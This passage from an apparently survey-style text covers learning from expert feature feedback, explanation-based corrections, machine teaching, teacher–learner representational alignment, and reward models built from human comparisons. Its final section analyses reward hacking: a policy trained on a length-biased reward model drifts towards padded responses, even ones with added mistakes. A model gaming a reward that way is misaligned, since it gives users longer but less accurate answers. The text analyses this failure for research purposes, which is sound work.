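*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme example of the benefit of feature feedback. Each item is an infinite list of yes-or-no properties, and one unknown property determines the label. A learner that receives only labels can make mistakes forever, but with feature feedback it makes only one, because the expert names the property in the first correction.

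An expert's explanation can introduce a property that the learner has never considered. This makes up for a missing feature only if the algorithm can check the property on every later item, which the theory assumes it can. The bird model can't use "long legs" until somebody measures the legs in the other photographs or trains a detector to find them.

The expert also has to name a difference between the groups, though she sees only two birds. If the cited warbler happens to have a damaged tail, she might mention the tail, which distinguishes only this pair. Her answer depends on which example the algorithm cites. A later section describes ways to retrieve examples that people also find similar.

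### When the expert breaks the protocol

Sabato treats any label or feature that does not fit the assumed groups as an exception. Some exceptions are human errors. Others come from unusual items, such as a patient with a rare condition that the available measurements can't identify.

Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, published the first algorithms that tolerate exceptions. With $k$ of them, the limit on mistakes grew in proportion to $m^2k + mk^2$. Sabato later reduced it to

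$$m(m-1) + mk$$

With ten groups and five exceptions, that is 140 mistakes, while the earlier expression is 750 before multiplying by a constant. The improvement comes mostly from deleting any rule that reaches $m$ conditions, because a rule built on correct feedback never needs more than $m-1$.

Bar Oz and colleagues dropped the assumption about groups and allowed any set of possible experts. They define a number $d$, the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee when the expert follows the protocol. To handle exceptions, their algorithm starts again from scratch whenever it has made more than $d$ mistakes. Each abandoned run has $d+1$ mistakes and must include at least one exception, so there are at most $k$ such runs. The last run adds at most $d$ mistakes, which gives a total of

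$$k(d+1) + d = (k+1)d + k$$

Bar Oz and colleagues prove that, for some sets of experts, no algorithm can do much better. With $d = 10$ and $k = 20$, the limit is 230 mistakes, and any algorithm makes at least 188 in the worst case. A learner that receives only labels handles exceptions much better. Its limit is $k$ plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{kd} + d$, where $d$ is now the equivalent number for learning from labels.

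In the worst case, a single exception can cause as many mistakes as the learner would make learning the whole task. The proof relies on experts whose explanations are useless until the learner has collected $d$ of them about the same cited example. If that example has the wrong label, all $d$ explanations are wasted. Real experts are probably more helpful. With Sabato's groups, where $d$ is proportional to $m^2$, an exception causes at most about $m$ mistakes.

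### Turning a correction into training examples

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) adds explanations to the query loop of active learning. Teso and Kersting call this approach explanatory interactive learning and their algorithm CAIPI. For each query, CAIPI shows its prediction and highlights the parts of the item that most influenced that prediction. It finds these parts with LIME, which varies the item's parts and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

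If the prediction is wrong, the expert corrects the label, as in ordinary active learning. If the prediction is right but the highlights are wrong, she marks the parts that should not have affected the prediction. For each marked part, CAIPI adds $c$ copies of the item to the training set, keeping the label but randomising or replacing that part. The part no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on it.

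Teso and Kersting tested these copies on pictures of clothing with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the patch's shade depended on the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a small neural network was 48% accurate on the test pictures. Adding one copy per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A program generated these corrections for every training picture, so the results indicate how much unlimited, perfect corrections can help.

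Another test used images of 25 coloured pixels. In each image, either the four corners matched and the three top-middle pixels all differed, or neither was true. Both rules gave the same labels, so labels alone could not show which rule the expert had in mind, but corrections could. Corrections worked well for a linear classifier that tends to use few features, but had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many. The second classifier could also represent either rule, so a correction can fail even when the right rule is in the hypothesis class.

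The experts in these experiments were simulated, and their reasons were already expressed in the model's features. In a test on online posts about religion, a statistical procedure selected the words treated as relevant.

A real expert's correct explanation can produce a false training example. Suppose a yellow bird 15 centimetres long, at (0.9, 15), has a stout beak. The bird model predicts "stout" with colour as the explanation, so the ornithologist marks colour as irrelevant. CAIPI then adds copies in other colours, all labelled "stout", and one of them could be at (0.1, 15), the same point as the dunnock, which has a slender beak. The copy's label is correct for a brown bird with the original bird's beak, but the model's features don't include the beak. If beak depth were a third feature, the copies would keep its value and do no harm.

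### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues change the loss instead of the data. The expert fills in a mask $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not affect the prediction for item $n$ and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

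Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if item $n$ has label $k$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that label, and $x_{nd}$ is the value of the feature. The derivative measures how much the predictions would change if that value changed slightly. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two penalties.

Suppose the bird model gives a heron a 90% chance of being "stout", mainly because of its length, and the ornithologist marks length as irrelevant. For a simple two-label model with weight $w$ on length and predicted probability $p$, the derivative is $w(1-2p)$. With $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the derivative is −0.4 and the penalty, its square, is 0.16. Training can reduce this penalty by moving $w$ towards zero.

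In the same formula, the derivative is zero at $p = 0.5$ whatever the weight. This is awkward for active learning, because uncertainty sampling prefers items with predictions near 0.5, and an explanation has no immediate effect at that point. The penalty applies only once the label has moved the prediction away from 0.5.

Ross and colleagues first used the 25-pixel images described above. Without a penalty, their network always learned the rule about corners. Penalising the corner pixels made it learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 masked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included masked images. When they penalised the pixels behind both rules, the network did no better than chance, since the penalty can stop a model from using a feature but can't supply a better one.

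They also suggest a procedure for experts who can't say in advance which inputs are irrelevant. It trains one model, then a second with a penalty for using the inputs the first relied on most, and so on until accuracy falls. The expert then chooses among accurate models that rely on different inputs.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer et al., 2020) applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of to its pixels. The task was to identify diseased sugar beet leaves photographed on agar. The networks were suspiciously accurate because they were using the agar. The experts marked the agar as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the networks.

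The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased leaves. Hyperspectral images record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral images | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

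The corrected networks are less accurate on unaltered images, where the agar still predicts the correct label. The improvement shows only on images with altered backgrounds. In a set of everyday photographs, another network had learned to recognise horses from a source tag in the corner. Correcting it lowered test accuracy from 78% to 73%, probably for the same reason. A team that looked only at ordinary test accuracy would have rejected useful corrections in both cases.

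The leaves also show a mismatch in the other direction. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, and some looked healthy in ordinary photographs. A plant scientist can say that the agar is irrelevant, but she can't mark the important part of a leaf that looks healthy to her.

### Explanations that improve more than the model does

A mask specifies which part of an image the model should use, but not which features of that part. If an ornithologist circles a beak because of its shape, a network can use only the circled region and still rely on the beak's colour.

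The most recent tests found this weakness and a more general one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts to the training images: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that tended to go with a type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The experts' masks were exact outlines of the clothing.

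They compared two ways of using the masks. One penalises or corrects the model's attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the image influenced the prediction. This includes a penalty much like Ross and colleagues'. The other changes the training images, for example by adding copies that show only the clothing. In the test images, shortcuts were assigned at random.

Correcting attributions increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on clothing-only copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but changed the attributions less. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the same test images. Some of the shortcuts were also weak, which left little to correct.

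Clothing-only copies worked best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which the mask removes completely. They worked less well against the colour cast, because the clothing inside the outline was tinted too. Similarly, the ornithologist's circle around the beak can't separate its colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

Dembinsky and colleagues also checked whether the attributions described the model's behaviour. If they do, altering the highest-scoring parts of an image should change the prediction most. With a strong patch shortcut, combining all the methods made the model more accurate and moved its attributions onto the clothing, but the attributions then described what the model responded to less faithfully. Training had apparently changed the explanation more than the behaviour. An expert who saw highlights in the right place would reasonably stop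 correcting the model, even if it still relied partly on the patch.

Explanations that are only mostly right may not help people much. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI system's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. They had 20 practice trials with feedback. The group with fully correct explanations was clearly doing better than chance by the seventh trial. The other groups, including the one with 85% correct explanations, never did clearly better than chance during practice.

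### Experiments with people

Explanations can at least help people notice that a model has learned the wrong rule. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions for a simple image classifier, with the same images, predictions and labels in each. The first session had no explanations. The other two explained predictions by highlighting pixels, which came to match the correct rule in the second session but not in the third.

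| Question | No explanations | Right explanations | Wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 11 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

The sample is small, and the students only judged the classifier. Correcting a model in a way that improves it is harder. Early researchers were optimistic. Raghavan, Madani and Jones found in *InterActive Feature Selection* that text classifiers could improve well beyond what active learning achieves if an oracle named the most predictive words. But the oracle has to know which words predict the label in the data, and a person who knows what the words mean may not know that.

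A word's usual meaning can differ from what it predicts in a model. In product reviews, the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, which puzzles people who see it in an explanation, as Qu, Arguello and Wang point out. One likely reason is that satisfied customers write "no problems". A model that treats words separately can't use the whole phrase, so it links "problems" itself to positive reviews. Someone going by the word's usual meaning might reasonably tell the model to ignore it or count it as negative, but that would be bad advice for this model.

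*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) studied this kind of editing in sentiment classification, using human participants and simulations. Participants could change which words the classifier used as features. On average, their changes did not improve the classifier, and could make it generalise worse through overfitting. Each choice is local, because a person adjusts the features to suit the few reviews they see, but the change applies to every review that contains the word. If the person bases the choice on patterns in the displayed training data, the model also counts the same evidence twice.

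In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai and colleagues (2020) showed annotators how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction for each query. These explanations helped annotators judge how far to trust the model and encouraged them to give richer feedback than a label. But they also increased annotators' mental workload and anchored their judgments to the model's. The effects depended on how well people knew the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy effortful thinking. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), which also discusses this study, adds that annotators in active learning have increasing difficulty giving correct labels, and claims that explanations can ease some of their problems.

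Cha (2025), in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, reports a more encouraging experiment with 127 doctors, none of them radiology specialists. They labelled chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, or as showing fluid in the lungs (oedema) or pneumonia. In each of four rounds, a doctor took a short test, studied seven X-rays from the model's training data for 12 seconds each, and then labelled 30 new ones. The model retrained on those labels. Roughly half of the doctors saw the correct diagnoses on the seven study images, and the rest saw the same kind of images without diagnoses.

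The table shows the advantage of the first group over the second in the final round, measured in standard deviations.

| Task | Doctors | Advantage in doctors' accuracy | Advantage in their models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 62 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Oedema or pneumonia | 65 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The groups had performed almost equally in the doctors' first test, so a few labelled examples evidently improved both the doctors and the models they trained. When Cha replaced the doctors with neural networks, the gain disappeared. Cha attributes the difference to people's ability to generalise from few examples, though the doctors also had years of medical training. Accuracy was measured on only 20 test images, and the model's queries were random, so the experiment does not test query selection.

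### The risk that experts copy the model

The doctors in Cha's experiment never saw the model's predictions or explanations, although Cha describes the experiment as the model passing its knowledge to them. They saw correct diagnoses, so they had no opportunity to copy the model's mistakes. Ghai and colleagues' annotators did see the model's predictions and explanations, and their judgments drifted towards the predictions. The evidence for teaching experts with verified examples is therefore much better than the evidence for showing them the model's own answers.

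Copying is particularly damaging when representations differ, because the expert mainly contributes information that the model lacks. Suppose the ornithologist would label every yellow warbler correctly on her own, but accepts the model's prediction of "stout" one time in five when she can see it. Out of 50 yellow warblers, ten enter the training set with the wrong label, and all ten reinforce the model's shortcut of inferring beak shape from colour. These errors are worse than those in ordinary pseudo-labels, because they count as expert labels and nobody is likely to check them.

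Teso and Kersting recommend hiding explanations in the first few rounds, when they are least reliable and most likely to direct the expert's attention to the wrong things. That reduces early confusion, but anchoring could become stronger later, once the model is usually right and people trust it. A simple alternative is to record the expert's label before showing her the prediction, then ask her to correct the explanation. She can still point out that the model used colour, but her label no longer depends on what it predicted. The explanation might still influence how she labels the next bird, so it would be worth hiding explanations completely for a random share of queries and comparing the two sets of labels.

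## Experiments that vary how far teacher and learner differ

The doctors and annotators in the last section probably represented their items differently from the models they trained, but nobody measured how differently. To find out how much a mismatch hurts learning, researchers have to control its size. Much of the work that does this builds on machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who knows both the right rule and the learner's algorithm should choose examples.

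### Choosing examples for a known learner

An earlier section described a model searching for the body length that separates slender-beaked birds from stout-beaked ones. It needed labels for about 100 randomly chosen examples to come within 1% of the threshold, or 7 labels if it chose its own queries. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to show the model only two examples, the longest slender-beaked bird and the shortest stout-beaked one.

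Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, explain the teacher's advantage in bits. A learner that doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no query can expect to gain at most one bit from it, because two possible answers have an entropy of at most one bit. A teacher knows the answer and can pick an example that rules out three quarters of the remaining rules, which gives the learner two bits.

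This advantage depends on knowing how the learner represents the examples. Suppose an ornithologist teaches a nearest-neighbour learner by showing it one bird of each kind. She judges birds by beak depth and chooses B and E, the average slender-beaked and stout-beaked birds.

| Bird | Beak depth | Body length | Correct label | Learner using beak depth | Learner using body length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
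| A | 4 mm | 10 cm | Slender | Slender | Stout |
| B | 5 mm | 16 cm | Slender | Example | Example |
| C | 6 mm | 12 cm | Slender | Slender | Stout |
| D | 10 mm | 19 cm | Stout | Stout | Slender |
| E | 11 mm | 11 cm | Stout | Example | Example |
| F | 12 mm | 17 cm | Stout | Stout | Slender |

A learner that measures beak depth labels the other four birds correctly. A learner that measures only body length gets all four wrong, because B is long for a slender-beaked bird and E is short for a stout-beaked one. If the teacher had shown B and F instead, the first learner would still have labeled every bird correctly, and the second would have been right about three of the remaining four. Of the nine pairs the teacher could have chosen, B and E are the worst for the second learner.

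### Teaching risk

Demonstrating the best behaviour can also backfire when a learner copies the teacher. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give the example of a corridor of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only the middle cell, so it tries to match only the teacher's visits to that cell. The table shows two demonstrations and, for each, the behaviour that the learner can't distinguish from it. It also gives the average reward per step once the agent has settled into its pattern.

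| Demonstration | Reward | Indistinguishable behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between cells 4 and 5 | 0.75 | Go left, then alternate between cells 1 and 2 | −0.75 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 0.25 | Go to the middle, then alternate between cells 3 and 2 | −0.25 |

The first demonstration is the best possible behaviour, but a learner that matches it perfectly by its own measure may do the exact opposite. The second demonstration is worse behaviour, but it limits how badly the learner can do.

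Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call teaching risk. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, $\langle \mathbf{w}^*, \phi(s)\rangle$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of situation $s$ and the list of weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ has length 1. The learner observes only $A\phi(s)$, where the matrix $A$ may drop features or mix them together. The teaching risk is

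$$\rho(A;\mathbf{w}^*) = \max_{v \in \ker A,\; \lVert v\rVert \le 1} \langle \mathbf{w}^*, v\rangle$$

Here $\ker A$ is the set of feature changes that the learner can't detect. The risk is therefore the largest change in true reward that an undetectable feature change of length 1 can cause, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose there are two features, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The risk is 0.6 if the learner detects only the first, and 0.8 if it detects only the second. A learner with a single feature that combined the two in exactly the right proportions would have a risk of 0, so the risk depends on which features the learner has rather than how many. In the corridor the risk is 1, because the only cell the learner can detect has no reward.

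If the learner matches the teacher's behaviour on everything it can detect, the difference between their true rewards satisfies

$$|R(\pi^T) - R(\pi^L)| \le \rho(A;\mathbf{w}^*)\,\lVert \mu(\pi^T) - \mu(\pi^L)\rVert$$

where $\pi^T$ and $\pi^L$ are the teacher's and learner's ways of behaving, and $\mu$ is the total of each feature that a behaviour collects, with later steps counting for less. With a risk of 0.6 and totals that are 5 apart, the learner loses at most 3.

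Haug and colleagues tested this in simulated grids with 100 features, using learners with random matrices. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but many learners did well even at fairly high risk. The risk is therefore a bound on how badly teaching can go, not a prediction of how it will go. High risk mattered least when distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, because a learner then needed to know about only one good place, however far away.

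In another test, the teacher gave the learner one new feature per round, always the one that would reduce the risk most. This worked much better than adding random features, but it requires a teacher who knows exactly what the learner can't detect. An ornithologist, for example, may not know that a model can't detect beaks.

### Separating a teacher's errors from her representation

A teacher can fail because she gives wrong labels or because she represents the items differently from the student. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task, GRADE, that varies these two causes independently. The teacher and the student see the same items arranged on grids, and an item's position stands for its features. The teacher reveals one labelled example of each class, and the student labels the rest.

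The researchers lower the alignment by swapping items on one of the grids, so that two neighbours on the teacher's grid may be far apart on the student's. They calculate the alignment from how far the swapped items move. A mirror image of the grid would count as badly misaligned by this measure even though every item would keep the same neighbours. However, random swaps are unlikely to produce a mirror image. The researchers make the teacher less accurate by giving it wrong labels for a share of the items. The teacher then uses the labels it has to find the centre of each class and picks its examples accordingly.

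In simulations with nearest-neighbour students, closer alignment between teacher and student helped the student at a given teacher error rate, unless that rate was very high. Some teachers who made many errors but were well aligned with their students taught better than accurate teachers who were poorly aligned.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then had simulated teachers teach 480 people. Some participants saw a 6 × 6 grid of blank cells, where position was the only feature. Others saw a 7 × 7 grid of stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by features such as neck length. The classes were either the grid's quadrants or its columns. With six levels of alignment, this made 24 conditions of 20 people each.

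People generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher was better aligned with them. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same accuracy as one with a simulated 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8. Participants saw only correct labels, and the researchers added the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and marking the participants again. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether good alignment can make up for mistakes that learners see.

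The effect of this re-marking is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a participant labelled a share $a$ of the items correctly and there are $K$ classes. If the researchers change each correct answer with probability $e$, and every other class is equally likely to replace it, the expected new score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)\,\frac{e}{K-1}$$

With four classes and a 40% error rate, a score of 80% becomes about 51%. This calculation doesn't account for how people react to bad teaching. In the 6 × 6 grid, the teacher labels only one of the nine cells in each quadrant, so a single wrong label could mislead a student about the whole quadrant. People might also notice a wrong label and ignore it. The trade-off between alignment and error is therefore a calculated result, unlike the finding about alignment, which comes from what participants did.

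The results were also less clear when the classes were columns. The correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the blank cells. Each correlation is based on only six levels of alignment, and the second was not statistically significant. Many participants didn't label by nearest neighbour, and several filled the grid with tile-like patterns. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people don't expect classes to form columns. The simulated teachers had chosen their examples for nearest-neighbour students, so the way these participants generalised added a second mismatch to the one the researchers had introduced.

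Further simulations gave one teacher a class of students with different representations. Even when the teacher chose examples to suit the whole class, average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, then levelled off. The researchers also tried matching students with teachers. When they drew students and teachers independently, average accuracy was 39% if every student had the most accurate teacher and 49% under the best possible assignment. The researchers' method of matching on both accuracy and alignment also averaged 39%, but it raised the accuracy of the top tenth of students from 57% to 61%.

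GRADE also reverses the usual roles in active learning by having machines teach people. The machines had only one chance to choose examples, whereas an ornithologist training a model might explain herself or change her approach after a failure.

### Why more alignment isn't always better

In GRADE's simulations, a student usually did better with a better-aligned teacher. In the comparison of 491 vision models described earlier, the models most aligned with people learned best from a few labels, but the least aligned models did better than moderately aligned ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shaped relation from the theory of communication over a noisy channel.

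Suppose the ornithologist teaches a model about a new bird through triplet comparisons with birds it already has. A fraction $\varepsilon$ of her comparisons are the wrong way round in the model's representation. If this happens at random, each comparison can convey at most

$$C_\varepsilon = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits, and the number of comparisons the model needs grows in proportion to $1/C_\varepsilon$.

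| Comparisons the wrong way round | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A model that gets 90% of the comparisons backwards can learn as fast as one that gets 10% backwards, if it can infer that it should reverse them. When it gets 50% backwards, the comparisons contain no information about where the bird belongs in the model's representation.

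The theory may not explain the experimental result. In the theory, learning is worst at 50% agreement, which is what two unrelated representations would produce. In the experiment, "medium" alignment means close to the average of the 491 models, which need not be 50% agreement. If the least aligned models still agreed with people on more than half the comparisons, then under the theory they should have learned worst. The theory also assumes that comparisons are reversed at random, but a model without a beak feature would get comparisons about beaks wrong and might get the rest right.

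Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that every model in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment with people but learned well from few labels. The family's design or training could also explain some of the good results at low alignment, and so part of the U shape.

The same pattern appeared when the models classified unusual pictures. The table shows average accuracy for the five most aligned models, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned, with alignment measured by Pearson correlation.

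| Test pictures | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and similar | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences are large, but they come from comparing only 15 of the 491 models. Across all 491, the correlation between accuracy on these pictures and distance from average alignment was only 0.17 to 0.24 after adjusting for accuracy on the original training task.

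Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that raising a model's alignment from low to medium could make the model worse, and that developers who can't reach high alignment might do better not to try. That goes further than the evidence, because the study compared different models and didn't change the alignment of any one model. A later section describes experiments that test this more directly by retraining a model on human judgments.

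Alignment was also less useful for predicting accuracy on pictures of clothing, and less still on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure it. A model's alignment with people on everyday objects may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it would learn from a radiologist. In fields where human intuitions are poor, such as protein folding, Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that a model should match the underlying physical laws instead of people.

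### People teaching a learner that lacks a feature

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, asked 87 people online to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. One version of the learner had no feature for shape, so it could not learn the rule for the outer ring.

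The learner assigned a probability $b(\theta)$ to each possible set of weights $\theta$ on features such as distance. When the teacher put object $s$ in bin $a$, it updated these probabilities by

$$b'(\theta) \propto p(a \mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

so weights that had predicted the teacher's choice gained probability. Without a shape feature, no set of weights could predict where all the outer-ring objects went.

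Each person taught the task twice, first without feedback and then with it. In the second round, the learner's character moved towards the bin where it expected each object to go before the object went to the correct one. Without feedback, people greatly overestimated how well the learner without a shape feature had understood the outer-ring rule. Feedback reduced this error, so it helped people recognise what the learner couldn't do.

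With feedback, people gave the learner without a shape feature more examples than before, and kept trying to teach the outer-ring rule until they realised that it was impossible. The learner's final performance was also significantly worse than without feedback. Huang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but one plausible reason is that the extra outer-ring examples contradicted the nearest-bin rule, which the learner could have learned. An ornithologist who sees a model fail on beaks might make the same mistake by labelling more birds with unusual beaks. Since everyone taught with feedback second, practice or fatigue could also have affected the results.

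Feedback improved final performance for another version of the learner, which had all the features but began with a strong bias toward assigning every object to the nearest bin. People responded by showing it more outer-ring objects, which this learner could use. Showing teachers the learner's predictions can therefore lead to the same change in teaching, which helps or hurts depending on whether the learner has the feature it needs.

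In a simulation, a teacher that considered every feature the learner might lack could use the feedback to identify the missing one. The study didn't test whether people can do this. A follow-up with 17 people and a real robot used only the version with the wrong initial expectation. The robot indicated its prediction by turning its head towards a bin, but eight of the 17 people didn't realise what its gaze meant.

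### People teaching a learner they misunderstand

People can also misjudge a learner that has all the right features. For *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs, with rewards and punishments, to walk home along a row of four tiles. The dogs differed in how they learned, including how much weight they gave to future rewards.

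Chuang and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher who knows how each dog learns could train all of them equally fast, in an average of 11 steps. People did best with a type of dog that ignored future rewards and let the latest reward or punishment largely replace what it had learned. They successfully trained about half of these dogs, taking about 21 steps. Two other types also ignored future rewards but gave all past rewards equal weight, and people succeeded with only 26% to 33% of those. With dogs that gave future rewards a weight of 0.9, they succeeded less than a quarter of the time. People seem to expect a learner to respond mainly to the latest reward or punishment. Letting them preview how each reward would change the dog's preferences made successful training slightly faster but did not significantly raise the success rate.

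In a paper released in August 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, Mirenzi and Admoni studied a different misunderstanding, in which teachers didn't know what the learner had already learned from someone else. In the study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The participants built pairs of arrangements, one better than the other, and took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see.

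In one condition, the robot gave no information about what it had learned. In another, it began each of the person's rounds by showing a pair of arrangements that summarised its current belief. In a third, it chose the pair that would best correct what the person probably believed about it. In simulations where the robot showed no such pairs, four alternating teachers needed about 1.1 rounds per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. Corrective pairs reduced this to about 0.95. Teachers who always knew what the learner had learned needed 0.8 rounds per feature, and a learner that chose its own queries needed 1.6.

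With people, the corrective statements also led to the most accurate final beliefs about the right arrangement, but the effects were small (0.30 standard deviations better than no statements and 0.24 better than summaries). The person's own teaching improved the robot more with corrective statements than with none, but not significantly more than with summaries.

Mirenzi and Admoni assume that the teacher and learner share the same features, so a corrective statement can update a teacher's outdated idea of what the robot has learned but can't reveal a feature the robot lacks. Huang and colleagues removed a feature, but they tested only one such gap. GRADE varied the degree of mismatch, but only with machine teachers. An experiment combining these last two designs, with people teaching a machine at several controlled levels of mismatch, would show how quickly an expert's correct examples become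 less useful as her representation and the model's grow more different.

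## Learning preferences from judges who see different features

The learners in the last section acted directly on what a person had taught them. Developers of chatbots and robots usually fit a reward model to people's comparisons instead, then train another model, the policy, to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. If the judges rely on a feature the reward model lacks, its scores are distorted, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour that it scores too highly.

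### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward $r$ and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the judge's actual choices most probable. Adding 10 to every reward would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons can only reveal differences.

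Mismatch matters more in preference learning than in ordinary classification. A bird classifier that can't detect beaks mislabels some photographs, but its error rate stays about the same as long as the photographs are similar. A policy generates its own responses, and training favours those with high scores, whatever the reason for the score. An error that affects one comparison in a hundred could therefore affect most of what the policy produces.

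### How length gets credit for accuracy

Suppose a judge cares only about accuracy, and each unit of accuracy $a$ is worth 2 to her. The reward model can measure a response's length $l$ but not its accuracy. In the responses she compares, longer ones tend to be more accurate:

$$a = 0.5\,l + u$$

where $u$ is the part of accuracy that is unrelated to length. Her reward is then

$$r = 2a = 2(0.5\,l + u) = l + 2u$$

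A least-squares fit of $r$ on length gives length a weight of exactly 1, although the judge gives it none. In general, the fitted weight on the visible feature is the judge's weight on that feature, plus her weight on the missing feature times the slope from regressing the missing feature on the visible one. Here that is $0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. More data only reduces the estimate's variation around 1.

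For comparisons, the result is approximate. The reward model is trained on choices instead of rewards, and because it can't measure $u$, it treats the judge's choices as partly random. This flattens the curve and shrinks the weight on length. If the difference in $u$ between two responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is about 0.6. It is still positive, and more comparisons don't remove it.

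The weight does little harm on responses like the ones the judge compared. The table uses the least-squares weight of 1.

| Response | Accuracy | Length | Judge's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short, then padded | 2 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Padded, with an added mistake | 1 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

The learned reward is right about the first two responses, which follow the usual relation between length and accuracy, but a policy trained on it would move towards the last two, where that relation no longer holds.

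A language model reads the whole response, so it has some information about accuracy, whereas colour and size leave out beak shape. But length is easier to measure than truth, so a reward model probably measures accuracy with much more noise than length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this case with a judge who cares only about content and a reward model that is given length and a noisy measure of content. Length still gains a spurious weight. In the example above, if the noise in the measure of accuracy varies as much as $u$ does, least squares gives the noisy measure a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, so including the noisy measure removes only half of the error in length's weight.

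The same thing can happen in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two sources of spurious weight in a simplified model of DPO. Preferred responses may be longer on average, or differences in length may be correlated with differences in the features that matter. Both are properties of the population the comparisons come from, so collecting more comparisons from it doesn't help. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that cancelling the average difference leaves the correlation in place. A developer could balance a dataset so that preferred and rejected responses have the same average length, and the policy could still learn to favour longer responses.

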